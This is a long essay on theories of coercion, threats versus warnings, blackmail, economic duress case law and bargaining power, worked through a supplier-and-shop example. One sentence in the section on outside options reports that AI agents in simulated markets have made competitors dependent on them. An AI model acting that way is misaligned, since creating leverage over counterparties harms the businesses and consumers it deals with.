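Wertheimer set out an earlier version in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* (Wertheimer 1983), as part of a debate about criminal pleas. He argued that the tests are independent, so pressure alone never makes a proposal wrongful. He imagined a patient who sues a doctor for $1,000,000. The doctor offers to settle for $200,000 and says that the alternative is a long trial. The patient, who fears losing, may feel there is no choice but to accept. The settlement is still voluntary, because the doctor has the right to defend the case in court.

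A proposal can also be wrongful when the target has an acceptable alternative. Zimmerman's example is "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer", where the victim loses almost as much by paying as by refusing. What counts as an acceptable alternative also depends on the demand. Taking a beating might not be an acceptable alternative to signing a contract, but it would be an acceptable alternative to committing murder.

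Under these tests, a supplier's threat to burn down the shop would clearly be coercive. The threat to dump goods is a less clear case, because a shop has no general right to keep its customers, and competitors routinely take them. To call that threat coercive, one would have to argue that selling below cost just to punish the shop is wrong in a way that ordinary competition isn't.

### The drowning man

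Suppose a man is drowning and a passer-by will save him only if he agrees to pay $10,000. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, uses this case to compare three baselines that he discussed. The first is what would happen without the passer-by. The man would drown, so the proposal is a very good offer. The second is what morality requires, so whether the proposal is an offer or a threat depends on whether the passer-by has a duty to save him. The third is how the proposal feels to the drowning man, who might be grateful, outraged or both.

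Suppose the passer-by has a duty to rescue the drowning man for free. The man then has a right to survive and keep his money, and the passer-by is threatening to let him drown unless he gives up $10,000. The man has no acceptable alternative, so the proposal is coercive. If the rescue were so dangerous that nobody had a duty to attempt it, the same proposal would be a hard bargain. In an intermediate case, a professional rescuer might owe the man help only at a reasonable fee, and he could then object only to any charge above that fee.

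Law and morality may also set different baselines. Kenneth Kipnis, a critic of plea bargaining, argued that an account based on legal duties couldn't explain what is wrong with extorting a promise from a drowning man, because a bystander may have no legal duty to rescue him. Brunk replied that a moral duty is enough.

### The owner of a rare book

Suppose a woman owns the only known copy of a book that a scholar needs to finish his life's work. She would sell it for as little as $1,000, and he would pay up to $9,000. She learns his limit, binds herself with one of Schelling's bets, and demands $8,900. On Wertheimer's account she isn't coercing him, however badly he needs the book, because refusing only leaves him without something he never had and has no right to. Under Frankfurt's conditions the answer is less certain, because the scholar can't get the book elsewhere and might call the price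 improper.

The baseline view thus separates binding oneself from threatening to take something away, which Schelling treated together. The owner has bound herself but has not threatened to take anything from the scholar. If she had already agreed to sell him the book for $1,000, the same demand for $8,900 would be a threat to break her promise and would leave him with less than he has a right to.

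Threats to destroy one's own property are harder cases for this view. Michael Philips, arguing against Wertheimer, imagined a gallery owner who owns the journals and photographs of an artist's dead grandparents. The owner threatens to destroy them unless the artist agrees to exhibit nowhere else for five years. Philips thought the threat was immoral but that a judge might still be right to enforce the agreement.

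Wertheimer answered that the artist may not have been under enough pressure for the agreement to be involuntary. He cited a case in which a husband signed over property after his wife threatened to publicise his affairs, and the court held that fear of embarrassment had not overcome his will. He also accepted that only certain kinds of wrong should count. That seems reasonable, but his account then also needs a theory of which wrongs count. The gallery owner may have a legal right to burn the photographs, so the artist can't easily point to a right that the threat would violate.

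### The prosecutor's plea offer

In plea bargaining, a prosecutor proposes a lighter charge or sentence if the defendant pleads guilty. Kipnis compared this to a gunman's demand because both force people to choose between a certain smaller loss and the risk of a much larger one. In *North Carolina v. Alford* (1970), a man charged with first-degree murder pleaded guilty to second-degree murder while insisting that he had shot nobody. He said he pleaded guilty because otherwise "they would gas me for it". He received 30 years in prison, and the Supreme Court held that his plea was voluntary.

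Alford was clearly under extreme pressure, so on Wertheimer's account, whether he was coerced depends on whether the prosecutor threatened to leave him worse off than he had a right to be. Brunk contrasts the prosecutor, who has no duty to reduce the charge, with the drowning man's rescuer, who has a duty to help. A defendant who refuses the deal and goes to trial therefore loses nothing he had a right to. Wertheimer argued that this kind of reasoning makes the Supreme Court's decisions consistent. The Court had also ruled that investigators could not threaten a police officer with the loss of his job to make him testify, and it could hold that this threat was wrongful as well as hard to resist.

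He didn't conclude that the Court was right about plea bargaining, because he thought a prosecutor's proposal might be wrongful in some other way. He also pointed out that society could have good reasons to abolish plea bargaining even if every plea were voluntary, for example if the practice weakened deterrence.

The baseline can be hard to find even when everyone agrees on the test. Suppose a defendant faces five years after a guilty plea and ten after a trial. The prosecutor is offering a five-year discount if the proper sentence is ten years, but threatening to add five years for going to trial if the proper sentence is five. Sentencing practice doesn't settle which description is correct, because where most defendants plead guilty and get a discount, the discounted sentence could become the normal one. In a 1956 survey of 240 judges that Brunk cites, 66 per cent considered a guilty plea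 relevant to the sentence, and a majority gave lighter sentences to defendants who pleaded guilty.

### Does the theory of rights do all the work?

Zimmerman raises the main objection to moral baselines. If we must know what people have a right to before we can say whether they were coerced, then calling a proposal coercive adds nothing to an argument about rights. People arguing over whether low wages are coercive, for instance, would first have to settle whether the economic system is just, and after that the question of coercion would no longer matter.

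Zimmerman also thinks that a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. People object to coercion because it takes away freedom. A robber's victim who hands over the money does what he most wants to do in the circumstances, but he did not want to face that choice. Zimmerman holds that one can explain this loss of freedom without first deciding who has which rights.

Legitimate threats are a further difficulty. Kiener's entry on coercion in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Many people would say the officer is coercing the gunman and is right to do so. If coercion always wrongs its target, the officer's threat cannot be coercion, and neither can much of what a state does to enforce its laws.

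One reply is that the law and ordinary speech also depend on judgements about rights. The American *Restatement of Contracts*, which Wertheimer quotes, provides that "acts or threats cannot constitute duress unless they are wrongful". Judges have no complete list of wrongful threats, so they work out the standard from earlier cases and general moral principles. In ordinary speech, as Kiener notes, people tend to think that a boss who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing an employee and that one who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not, even though the employee might lose the same job in both cases.

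Wertheimer added that his test doesn't presuppose a particular theory of rights. A believer in free markets who counts very few threats as wrongful could use it, and so could a supporter of regulation who counts many. This makes the test a good description of how people argue about agreements, but it also confirms part of Zimmerman's objection. If the supplier and the shop disagree about whether dumping is fair competition, they can't settle this by asking whether the supplier is being coercive.

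How much this matters depends on why one is asking. A court deciding whether to enforce a contract has to consider rights, because it needs to know whether one side wronged the other. But one can tell whether the police officer is controlling the gunman by threats without considering rights. According to *Coercion and coercive offers*, Wertheimer himself rejects a single definition for every purpose, since the pressure that makes a confession invalid may not be enough to excuse a crime. Even for contracts, the law has no settled answer, and Kiener and Patterson (2026) write in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* that it has long struggled with how to treat economic pressure.

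Blackmail is a problem for the moral baseline even when people agree about rights. Someone who knows about a crime may report it to the police, and the criminal has no right to their silence. Yet most people would call it coercive to threaten to report the crime unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. The moral baseline alone can't explain this, because reporting him would leave him no worse off than he has a right to be. Kiener says some philosophers add a rule against improperly linking a permissible act to an unrelated demand. That rule concerns what the blackmailer does with the information. The philosopher Scott Anderson objects more generally that baselines draw attention to the target's situation and away from the coercer's methods and power.

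## The view that coercion lies in what the coercer does

Scott Anderson thinks that baseline theories leave out what makes one person able to coerce another. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he points out that under Nozick's conditions the coercer need only make a threat, intend it to change what the target does, and believe that it will. A man with a gun and a child with a water pistol can both meet these conditions, but only the man has the power to force someone to hand over their money.

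### Coercion as a use of power

Anderson argues that power explains why people give in to threats even though, as Ellsberg noted, carrying one out usually harms whoever made it. Robbery works because a gunman can do terrible harm while suffering little himself, and it would be unwise to test whether he is perfectly rational. Differences in power also make bluffing easier for coercers than for their victims, since a victim who pretends not to care about being shot may get shot. The movements led by Gandhi and Martin Luther King made threats futile by refusing to comply, but this took many people acting together, and they suffered greatly first.

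On Anderson's account, coercion is the use of such power to constrain what someone else does. His central case is the ability to use force or violence without suffering the same in return. Death, injury or imprisonment would stop people from doing almost everything they want to do, so someone who can inflict them can attach nearly any demand to the threat. A gunman who demands a wallet could have demanded something else. He differs from a flood that leaves someone with an equally bad choice because he chooses his victim, can raise his demand, and may come back stronger if the victim pays.

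This account doesn't require a moral judgement, so it covers both a robber and a police officer who uses threats to disarm him. Anderson thinks we need such a concept because the state stops private groups from using threats to enforce even good causes. The state must be objecting to the method, since a group's purpose may be as good as the state's.

A robber with a fake gun seems to be a counterexample, because he coerces people without having the power to shoot them. Anderson replies that the robber draws on power that others have established with real guns. If too many people bluffed, victims would stop believing such threats. Anderson also counts a serious threat as coercion when the victim refuses to comply or would have done the same thing anyway. For example, criminal law constrains even people who have no wish to break it.

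The account applies less clearly to commerce. Anderson says that people can also coerce with economic power and social status, which he suggests understanding by analogy with violence. But a shop that loses 20 can still do most of what it wants, and any strong competitor could inflict the same loss. Depending on whether this kind of power counts, the theory either treats a lot of hard bargaining as coercion or misses much of the economic pressure that people complain about. Anderson's defence is that a theory should explain the clear cases first and leave the disputed ones for later, which is reasonable but doesn't help anyone who has to judge the supplier.

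The philosopher Grant Lamond puts more weight on the coercer's intention. In his view, a coercer proposes to do something unwelcome because it is unwelcome. This account fits the supplier's plan to dump its goods well, since the plan's only purpose is to hurt the shop. Anderson objects that the account also fits trivial threats, which may be no worse than rude.

### Contrived threats

A test that suits commerce better depends on what the threatener would have done if it had been unable to make a threat. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, calls a threat contrived if the threatener would not have carried out the threatened act in that case, and a warning if it would have. The test is for threats of lawful acts, since the law already has grounds to condemn threats of unlawful ones.

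Suppose the supplier and the shop have signed a contract that gives the supplier 40 and the shop 60. In the middle of the season, when the shop can no longer stock another brand, the supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless its share rises to 50. The table compares a supplier that has no good alternative with one that has a new offer from another buyer, worth 49 after any damages for breaking the contract.

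| | Deliveries continue as agreed | Deliveries stop | Deliveries continue on the new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier with no good alternative | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supplier with a new offer | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| Shop | 60 | 10 | 50 |

The shop will give in to either supplier, because 50 is better than 10. The threat from the supplier with no good alternative is contrived, because that supplier profits from making the deliveries and would have kept making them if it had been unable to threaten. If courts refuse to enforce the new terms, it has no reason to make the threat, and the shop keeps its 60. The supplier with a new offer would have left, so if the law prevented it from renegotiating, it would get 49 instead of 50, and the shop would get 10 instead of 50.

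Even a supplier with a good offer can't demand whatever it likes. If it asked for 58, its threat would be contrived, because a little over 49 would be enough to keep it delivering. A ban on contrived threats still allows useful changes to a contract. If a change would help the supplier more than it hurts the shop, the supplier can pay the shop to agree.

Elhauge applies the test to *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971). Austin supplied gear parts to Loral, which made radar sets for the US Navy. When Loral won a second Navy contract, it said it would buy from Austin only the parts on which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin threatened to stop deliveries under the first contract unless it got the whole order and higher prices, even for parts it had already delivered. Loral gave in, and New York's highest court found duress. Austin had blamed rising costs, but it probably wouldn't have insisted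 on making more gear parts if it was losing money on them.

The test also resolves the dumping case, which Wertheimer's account left unclear. Even if the supplier has every right to sell its goods below cost, it would lose 5 by doing so and would do it only to put pressure on the shop, so its threat is contrived. The supplier with a grudge would dump the goods anyway, so strictly speaking it is giving a warning. Elhauge nevertheless defends courts that disregard motives like anger, because anger is easy to fake and people can work themselves into it to make their threats more believable.

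The test doesn't help when two parties are dividing a gain. A supplier that insists on 40 would accept 11 if it couldn't hold out for more, so its threat to walk away is contrived. But the shop would accept 31, so its threat is contrived too. Elhauge admits this and would enforce whatever deal they reach, because it leaves both sides better off. The test therefore rules out threats to break a contract or do extra harm but allows ordinary haggling. That distinction is sensible, but the test produces it only because the two sides' threats offset each other.

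A court may also find it hard to know what somebody would have done if threats had been impossible. Elhauge would look for an objective reason, such as a rise in costs or a better offer, and accept that courts will sometimes get it wrong. This might be easier to determine for an AI negotiator, because one could run the same system again without letting it make threats.

### Three ways to tell a threat from a warning

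Schelling and Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. As Elhauge reads him, Schelling counts a statement as a warning if carrying it out was already in the speaker's interest just before they spoke. Suppose the supplier first signs a contract that makes it pay a large penalty if the shop refuses its terms and the supplier doesn't dump its goods. Dumping is then its best option after a refusal, so by Schelling's definition it is giving a warning. Elhauge still considers the threat contrived, because the supplier would never have signed the contract if it couldn't have used it against the shop.

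Nozick sometimes compares the threatened act with what the target expected beforehand. Nearly everyone who signs a contract expects the other side to keep it, so on this comparison nearly every threat to break a contract counts as a threat in his sense, even when it comes from a supplier who has received a better offer.

Elhauge's test also gives a different answer from Nozick's about the slave owner who offers to skip a beating. Because the owner would have beaten the slave anyway, the test classes his proposal as a warning, which seems badly wrong. Elhauge's reply to cases like this is that silencing the person would not stop the immoral act, so the law should punish the act itself. That may be good advice to a court deciding which agreements to enforce, but it doesn't show that the slave is free from coercion.

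### Why credibility is a poor test

The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar argue that courts should enforce a changed contract if the threat behind it was credible. They take the threat as given and reason that its target may do better with a binding agreement than by suffering the threatened harm. Elhauge objects that the law can affect whether people make such threats, and that many contrived threats are credible.

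The supplier with no good alternative would lose money if it stopped deliveries for good. But, like Schelling's landlords, it can proceed in small steps, holding back one day's delivery at a time. Each day of delay hurts the shop, so the supplier can expect the shop to give way soon, which makes the threat of each step believable. A supplier can also make its threat credible on purpose, for instance by running up debts so that it could not pay damages. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar make an exception for tactics like this. Elhauge doesn't need an exception, because nobody would use these tactics without the prospect of making a threat.

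The credibility test can also be circular. A supplier may carry out a costly threat to build a reputation that will win it better terms from other customers. This pays only if courts enforce those terms. The threat is therefore credible if courts enforce such agreements and not if they don't, so either policy would satisfy the test.

A threat can be effective even if the coercer will almost certainly not carry it out. Somebody who holds a gun to a business partner's head and demands a change to their contract has nothing to gain by firing, but most people would sign to avoid even a 1 per cent chance of death.

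### The puzzle of blackmail

It is usually legal to reveal an embarrassing secret, and it is legal to ask someone for money, but it is a crime to ask for money in return for keeping the secret. Elhauge explains this by asking whether the blackmailer would have revealed the secret anyway.

Most blackmailers would not publish a secret if they couldn't demand money for their silence, because collecting proof takes effort, publishing it risks a libel suit, and they gain nothing from publication itself. Without the threat, the victim would have kept both the secret and the money. Blackmail of this kind is contrived, and it rewards people for digging up secrets they have no other use for.

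If an investigative reporter is about to publish a story and offers to drop it for a fee, the reporter is giving a warning. The person the story exposes would rather pay than see it published, so both gain from the deal, but the people who would have learned the secret lose out. If the secret concerns a crime, their interest in knowing it is strong enough to make the deal invalid, even though the reporter hasn't coerced anybody.

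This explanation doesn't easily account for laws that punish the reporter even when the public has little interest in the secret. Elhauge suggests that lawmakers wrote these laws broadly because courts can't easily tell which blackmailers would have published. He also points out that most lawsuits end with one side paying and the other agreeing to keep quiet, which would count as blackmail under many broad definitions, though nobody treats it as blackmail. By the time they settle, the parties have already gathered the information and usually dislike each other, so they might well have revealed it anyway.

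English judges have paid more attention to what the blackmailer asks for. Lord Atkin said in 1937 that one has to justify "not the threat, but the demand", and vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* traces this remark into the modern law of contract. A lender who threatens to sue over an unpaid debt can justify the demand, but a blackmailer usually can't. In a 2018 case, a court asked whether there were reasonable grounds for the demand and whether reasonable, honest people would think the threat a proper way to back it up. Kiener and Patterson observe that this just moves the argument to what counts as reasonable.

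### How courts draw the line

In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* lets people escape a contract if an improper threat led them to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. Improper threats include threats to commit a crime, to have someone prosecuted, to bring a lawsuit in bad faith, and to break a contract in breach of the duty of good faith. A threat to do something that would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the threatener is also improper if the resulting terms are unfair. This last rule comes close to Elhauge's test, because people seldom do things that don't benefit them except as leverage.

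Courts used to ask whether a threat had overcome the victim's free will. As Kiener and Patterson point out, even someone at gunpoint weighs the options and makes a choice.

English law allows harder bargaining. The leading decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), and the court's press summary sets out the facts. Times Travel was a travel agent that sold almost nothing but tickets for flights to and from Pakistan, which only Pakistan International Airline operated. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement, as it was entitled to do. This would have put Times Travel out of business, so it signed a new agreement and gave up any claim to the unpaid commission.

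All five judges let the agreement stand. They accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but disagreed about when. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, said that the conduct must be so reprehensible that it would be unconscionable to enforce the contract. He found two kinds of case in which English courts had recognised such duress. In one, someone uses knowledge of a crime to get a benefit from the offender or a close relative of the offender. In the other, someone who faces a legal claim uses illegitimate means to manoeuvre the claimant into giving it up.

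*The Cenk K* (2012) shows the kind of manoeuvring Lord Hodge had in mind. A ship's owners had agreed to hire it to a customer to carry scrap metal to China, but then hired it to somebody else. They promised a substitute ship and full compensation, so the customer didn't look for another one. Once time was short, they said the customer could have the substitute only if it gave up its claims for the delay. The airline, by contrast, had used only its rights under the contract.

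Lord Burrows would have asked whether the airline had deliberately made Times Travel more vulnerable and whether it honestly believed it didn't owe the commission. It did believe this, so Times Travel lost on his test as well. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *The final word on lawful act duress*, the majority thought such a test would be hard to apply because companies often can't be sure of their legal position, and good lawyers may disagree about it. Lord Burrows thought the majority's own approach was uncertain. Elhauge's test would have depended instead on whether the airline would have cut the tickets if it couldn't have used the cut to get rid of the claim.

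Lord Hodge also explained that English law has no general rule against exploiting unequal bargaining power, and leaves the control of monopolies to Parliament. In an earlier case, the only English distributor of certain cigarettes delivered a load to the wrong warehouse, and thieves stole it. The distributor wrongly but honestly believed that the customer had to pay for the load, and threatened to withdraw the customer's credit if it didn't. The customer paid £17,000 and could not get it back. New Zealand's Court of Appeal took a similar view of a shareholder with 6.2 per cent of a company, who refused to join a valuable sale until the other owners paid him far more than his proportionate share. The court said he could act in his own interest, even if he was being "unexpected and ungenerous".

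### Why the boundary is still unsettled

Kiener and Patterson argue that pressure can't be what separates coercion from legitimate bargaining, because business always involves pressure. They borrow two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty in which a man wants to get into a nightclub's VIP area. In the first, he threatens to stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner is under equal pressure in both cases, but only the threat to spread rumours invalidates the owner's consent.

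Kiener and Patterson also reject the rule that the victim must have had no reasonable alternative. Suppose a manufacturer urgently needs a part to fulfil a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would do the manufacturer about as much damage as missing the deadline, so it could reasonably refuse. Under the American rule, this might mean there was no duress. Kiener and Patterson think the supplier's behaviour is clearly coercive, because both the manufacturer's options are so bad. Elhauge's test would probably condemn it too, if the supplier would otherwise have sold the part at its usual price. An English court might well enforce the deal, since Lord Hodge says a supplier in a strong position may impose harsh terms.

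Kiener and Patterson propose that someone who obtains an agreement by improper pressure loses the right to enforce it. What counts as improper depends on the relationship between the parties. Two companies may bargain aggressively, but a trustee who puts even mild pressure on a beneficiary can lose the right to enforce the agreement. Employers and businesses that sell to consumers face limits between these two extremes. A company's AI agent could therefore press another company in ways that would be improper with a consumer. The victim also has responsibilities, and a large company that could have gone to court at the time may not be able to claim duress later.

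The theory is difficult to apply because people often disagree about what a relationship permits. The supplier of the urgent part may say that raising prices in an emergency is normal business, and anyone applying the theory has to decide whether that is right before deciding whether the manufacturer must pay. Kiener and Patterson accept that their account is more complicated than a single test, but they don't think a simpler account is possible.

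## Using a weak outside option and creating one

The three accounts of coercion differ most clearly over a party that has nowhere else to go. Suppose again that the supplier and the shop can make 100 together, while the supplier could make 10 elsewhere and the shop could make 30 with another brand. An equal split of the gain gives the shop 60. If the shop had no other brand to stock, the same split would give it only 45. The supplier might get the extra 15 in any of these ways:

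- **It finds the shop without alternatives.** The maker of the other brand has gone bankrupt, and the supplier raises its price.
- **It hides an alternative.** The other brand is still available, but the supplier tells the shop that production has ended.
- **It makes the shop dependent.** The supplier buys the other brand, closes it down and then raises its own price. AI agents in simulated markets have also made competitors dependent on them.
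- **It threatens to cut off a dependent shop.** A contract gives the shop 60. In the middle of the season, when the shop can't restock from anyone else, the supplier says it will stop deliveries unless the shop accepts 45.

| What the supplier does | Coercion as the power to bind and hurt | Coercion as falling below a moral baseline | Coercion as something the coercer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the shop without alternatives | Ordinary bargaining power | Hard bargaining | Hard bargaining |
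| Hides an alternative | An advantage, but no threat | Fraud | Fraud |
| Makes the shop dependent | Bargaining power, gained by hurting the shop | Coercive only if the shop had a right to the alternative | Probably coercive if the aim was to gain leverage |
| Threatens to cut off a dependent shop | Coercive if the shop believes it | Coercive | Coercive |

On Schelling's account, the terms depend on what the shop expects to have if it refuses. The bankruptcy, the lie and the purchase therefore help the supplier equally. The threat to stop deliveries is less certain to work. The supplier makes 40 under the contract and only 10 elsewhere, so the shop may not believe the supplier would carry out the threat.

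Under a moral baseline like Wertheimer's, a shop has no general right to a low price, so a supplier that did not cause the shop's trouble is only bargaining hard. The lie wrongs the shop, but a shop that refuses can still look for its 30. The shop has a right to the deliveries in its contract, but it is less clear whether it has a right to a market in which nobody buys up and closes the other brand.

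If coercion lies in what the coercer does, closing the other brand looks worse, because the supplier created the power it then uses. Elhauge's test for contrived threats supports the same conclusion if the supplier would have kept a profitable brand open had it been unable to squeeze the shop. But he designed the test for threats, and this supplier has only raised its price.

The threat to stop deliveries is also harder to classify if there is no contract and the supplier has just been delivering on the old terms. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, compares what a person would get by complying and by refusing, with and without the proposal. He applies this to Nozick's addict, whose usual supplier will now give him the drug only if he beats somebody up. If the addict can readily buy from another dealer for $20, refusing leaves him no worse off and the proposal is an offer. If he can't,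 refusing means going without, and the proposal is part threat, part offer.

Stevens admits that his test makes any monopolist's price rise partly a threat, although it seems to be just a worse offer. Frankfurt avoided this result by counting a refusal to supply as a threat only if the price is unfair or improper. Stevens replies with the case of an employer who tells an embezzler to stop stealing or lose her job. The employer's demand is fair, but he is still threatening her.

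### Zimmerman's two factory owners

Zimmerman tries to distinguish using a person's weakness from creating it, without first deciding who has a right to what. He starts from a dispute about wages. Nozick held that a worker who must choose between a bad job and starving still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else has acted within their rights. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson argued that workers without capital are coerced because they have no choice about selling their labour. Zimmerman rejects both views. He argues that whether a wage offer is coercive doesn't depend on who has acted within their rights, and that having no access to better terms isn't enough to make it coercive.

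He imagines two factories on an island, both with much worse jobs than on the mainland. The owner of the first factory kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach, and plans to return the next day to offer him a job that will keep him from starving. The owner of the second factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, sees the man's plight and makes the same kind of offer first. Both offers are genuine, since the man would rather work than starve, and both owners exploit his misfortune. But only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because only he put the man in a position where he had to accept such terms.

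On this account, an offer is coercive if and only if:

1. the recipient would strongly prefer some other feasible situation to the one he is in when he gets the offer;
2. the person making the offer prevents him from being in it.

The slave owner who offers to skip a beating meets both conditions even if someone else enslaved the victim, because the owner keeps the victim from going free. The owner would lose a lot by freeing the victim, but Zimmerman doesn't think this makes freedom unfeasible. Zimmerman would count the proposer's losses only when the proposer is merely failing to help.

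Zimmerman's two penicillin cases resemble that of the supplier and the shop. In the first, someone quietly buys up the whole supply and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that this person coerces the patient. In the second, an accident destroys everyone else's stock, and the owner of what remains charges the same price. This owner is only exploiting the patient. By this reasoning, the supplier that closes the other brand coerces the shop, while the supplier that benefits from the bankruptcy doesn't. The conditions might even cover the lie, since the shop would have had its alternative if the supplier had told the truth.

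But a supplier can also eliminate the other brand by making better goods. The shop then loses its alternative because of something the supplier did, yet few people would call the supplier's next price rise coercive. One could exclude this case by requiring that the supplier meant to make the shop vulnerable. Zimmerman considers such a condition using the example of two prosecutors who each charge a defendant with heroin trafficking and later offer a plea to a lesser charge. The first has a strong case and thinks of the deal only after bringing the charge, while the second has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, but he isn't sure whether coercion always requires this kind of intention.

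An editor of the journal that published the essay put a harder pair of cases to Zimmerman. In one, a man steals a car that somebody needs to earn a living, then offers to return it in exchange for a disagreeable task. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it from the man, who takes it back and offers it on the same terms. The man removes the same alternative in both cases, so if only the first offer is coercive, rights do matter to whether an offer is coercive. Zimmerman says that his intuitions about the second case are unclear, and that accepting a good theory may mean giving up some intuitions.

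Whether a wage offer is coercive on this account depends on facts that Zimmerman leaves open. Early factory workers may have been better off in their villages. If so, and if factory owners stopped them from going back while village life was still possible, the owners' wage offers were coercive. Later employers might meet the same condition by breaking unions or threatening to move their plants. Other cases are unclear. When workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steelworks that its owners were closing, they couldn't raise the capital from investors, although a study had found the plant viable. The investors may have prevented a better alternative, or they may only have declined to help.

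In a competitive market, a worker would face the same wages if any one employer disappeared. A single employer's offer can therefore be coercive only compared with a world where no employer makes such offers. Whether it is coercive then depends on what employers did together, and Zimmerman admits that he doesn't know how much coordination coercion would require.

### Exploitation in deals that help both sides

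Exploitation here means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. It can occur without a threat, and even when the deal benefits both sides. The second factory owner saves the man from starving, and the shop that pays more after the bankruptcy still gets 45 instead of nothing. Zimmerman says that if the island wage is unfairly low, the second owner wrongs the man once, by offering it, while the kidnapper wrongs him twice, by making him dependent and then exploiting him. He allows that an exploiter may be as much to blame as a coercer, and that a promise to an exploiter may be as void as a promise to a coercer.

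Calling an offer exploitative doesn't settle whether to forbid it, because a ban may deprive the weaker side of a deal it wants. Wertheimer illustrated this with a mother whose child will die without expensive surgery. A millionaire offers to pay for the operation if she becomes his mistress. Wertheimer thought the millionaire was exploiting her but not coercing her, and that a ban on such offers would only take away her chance to save the child. He took a different view of an employer who demands sex in return for a job, because employers forbidden to make that demand would still need workers and would have to hire them on better terms.

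In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier accepts Wertheimer's definition of coercion but objects that Wertheimer looks at each deal too much in isolation. Wertheimer compared the mother to a patient with gangrene who must choose between amputation and death. No rule about what doctors may propose could give the patient a third option, but a right to health care would give the mother one. Permitting a kind of deal can also create a market that makes weak people weaker. Gauthier cites Norman Daniels's argument that extra pay for dangerous work tends, over time, to increase the inequalities that lead people to accept such work. Wertheimer conceded that there is a case for banning exploitative deals if allowing them reduces the pressure to remove the injustice behind them.

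The supplier resembles the employer more than the millionaire. If a rule capped the supplier's share at 40 after the bankruptcy, it would still make 30 more than it could elsewhere, so it would keep selling and the shop would get its 60 back. A cap below 10 would end the deal. Muthoo makes a similar point about minimum wages. People who have been unemployed for a long time may accept almost any wage because they can't afford to wait, so employers can take most of the gain from hiring them. A legal minimum strengthens the workers' position.

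Some philosophers think the main wrong in coercion is the unequal power itself. Lovett (2024) argues in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* that a mugger wrongs his victim by putting the victim under his power. This might explain why making the shop dependent seems wrong even before the supplier asks for anything. But the bankruptcy puts the shop under the supplier's power just as completely, so one would still need something like Zimmerman's second condition to say what the supplier has done wrong.

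### Whether markets coerce

Defenders and critics of free markets both treat coercion as a mark against an economic system, but according to *Bargaining Advantages and Coercion in the Market*, they disagree about what coercion requires. Many libertarians say that an exchange is coercive only if someone violates another person's rights. The legal scholar Robert Hale argued in 1923 that coercion is present throughout the market, because the state enforces owners' rights to keep others away from what they need. He thought that workers who withhold their labour coerce employers too, and that changing who owns what only redistributes the coercion.

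Writers on both the left and the right have recently revived Hale's argument. Matt Zwolinski, in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), replies that it applies equally well to people's rights over their own bodies. By Hale's reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who will die without it. Zwolinski also rejects the libertarian answer because it assumes that existing property rights are just, which is often the question in dispute.

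Zwolinski proposes to count as coercion any restriction that people impose through institutionally backed power, and then to ask how much it matters. That depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. Coercion is serious in a company town where the only employer pays barely enough to live on, but much less so where workers have a safety net and many employers to choose from. Likewise, a shop that relies on one brand for most of its income would have a stronger complaint than a supermarket that stocks hundreds of brands.

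These questions are about how weak someone's position is, so the answers don't depend on whether the employer drove out its competitors or was simply the only one to come to town. On Zimmerman's account, the second employer might be exploiting its workers but wouldn't be coercing them. Zwolinski's approach seems more useful for deciding which workers need help, and Zimmerman's for deciding whether the employer is responsible for their weak position.

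### When attacking an alternative pays

A supplier has a reason to remove the shop's alternative only if doing so changes the terms. Under the equal-split formula, removing it lowers the shop's share from 60 to 45, so the supplier could profitably spend up to 15 to do so.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called it naive to treat outside options this way. They argued that an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise leave and take it. This is the outside option principle, which Muthoo's house-sale example also illustrates.

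To see how it works, suppose that the supplier and the shop take turns making offers, one a day, and that each day's delay makes any deal worth 1 per cent less to both. Suppose also that whoever makes an offer can expect to keep x. The other side could refuse and make its own offer tomorrow, when it would keep x, which is worth 0.99x today. It will therefore accept 0.99x now, which gives:

x = 100 − 0.99x, so x = 100/1.99, or about 50.25

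The side that receives the first offer gets about 49.75. If offers come faster, so that less value is lost with each delay, both shares approach 50.

An alternative worth 30 still makes no difference, because the shop would do worse by taking it than by accepting 50. If the alternative were worth 65, the shop would leave rather than accept 50, so the supplier would have to offer it 65. The supplier would do so, since the remaining 35 is more than the 10 it could get elsewhere. The shop thus gets the larger of 50 and the value of its alternative, as long as this leaves the supplier with at least 10.

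| Value of the shop's alternative | Shop's share under the equal-split formula | Shop's share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 77.5 | 65 |
| 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 |
| 0 | 45 | 50 |

Under the principle, a supplier gains nothing by destroying an alternative worth 30. If the alternative is worth 65, reducing it to 50 gains the supplier 15, twice as much as under the formula, but reducing it further wastes money. The same reasoning applies to lying about the alternative's value.

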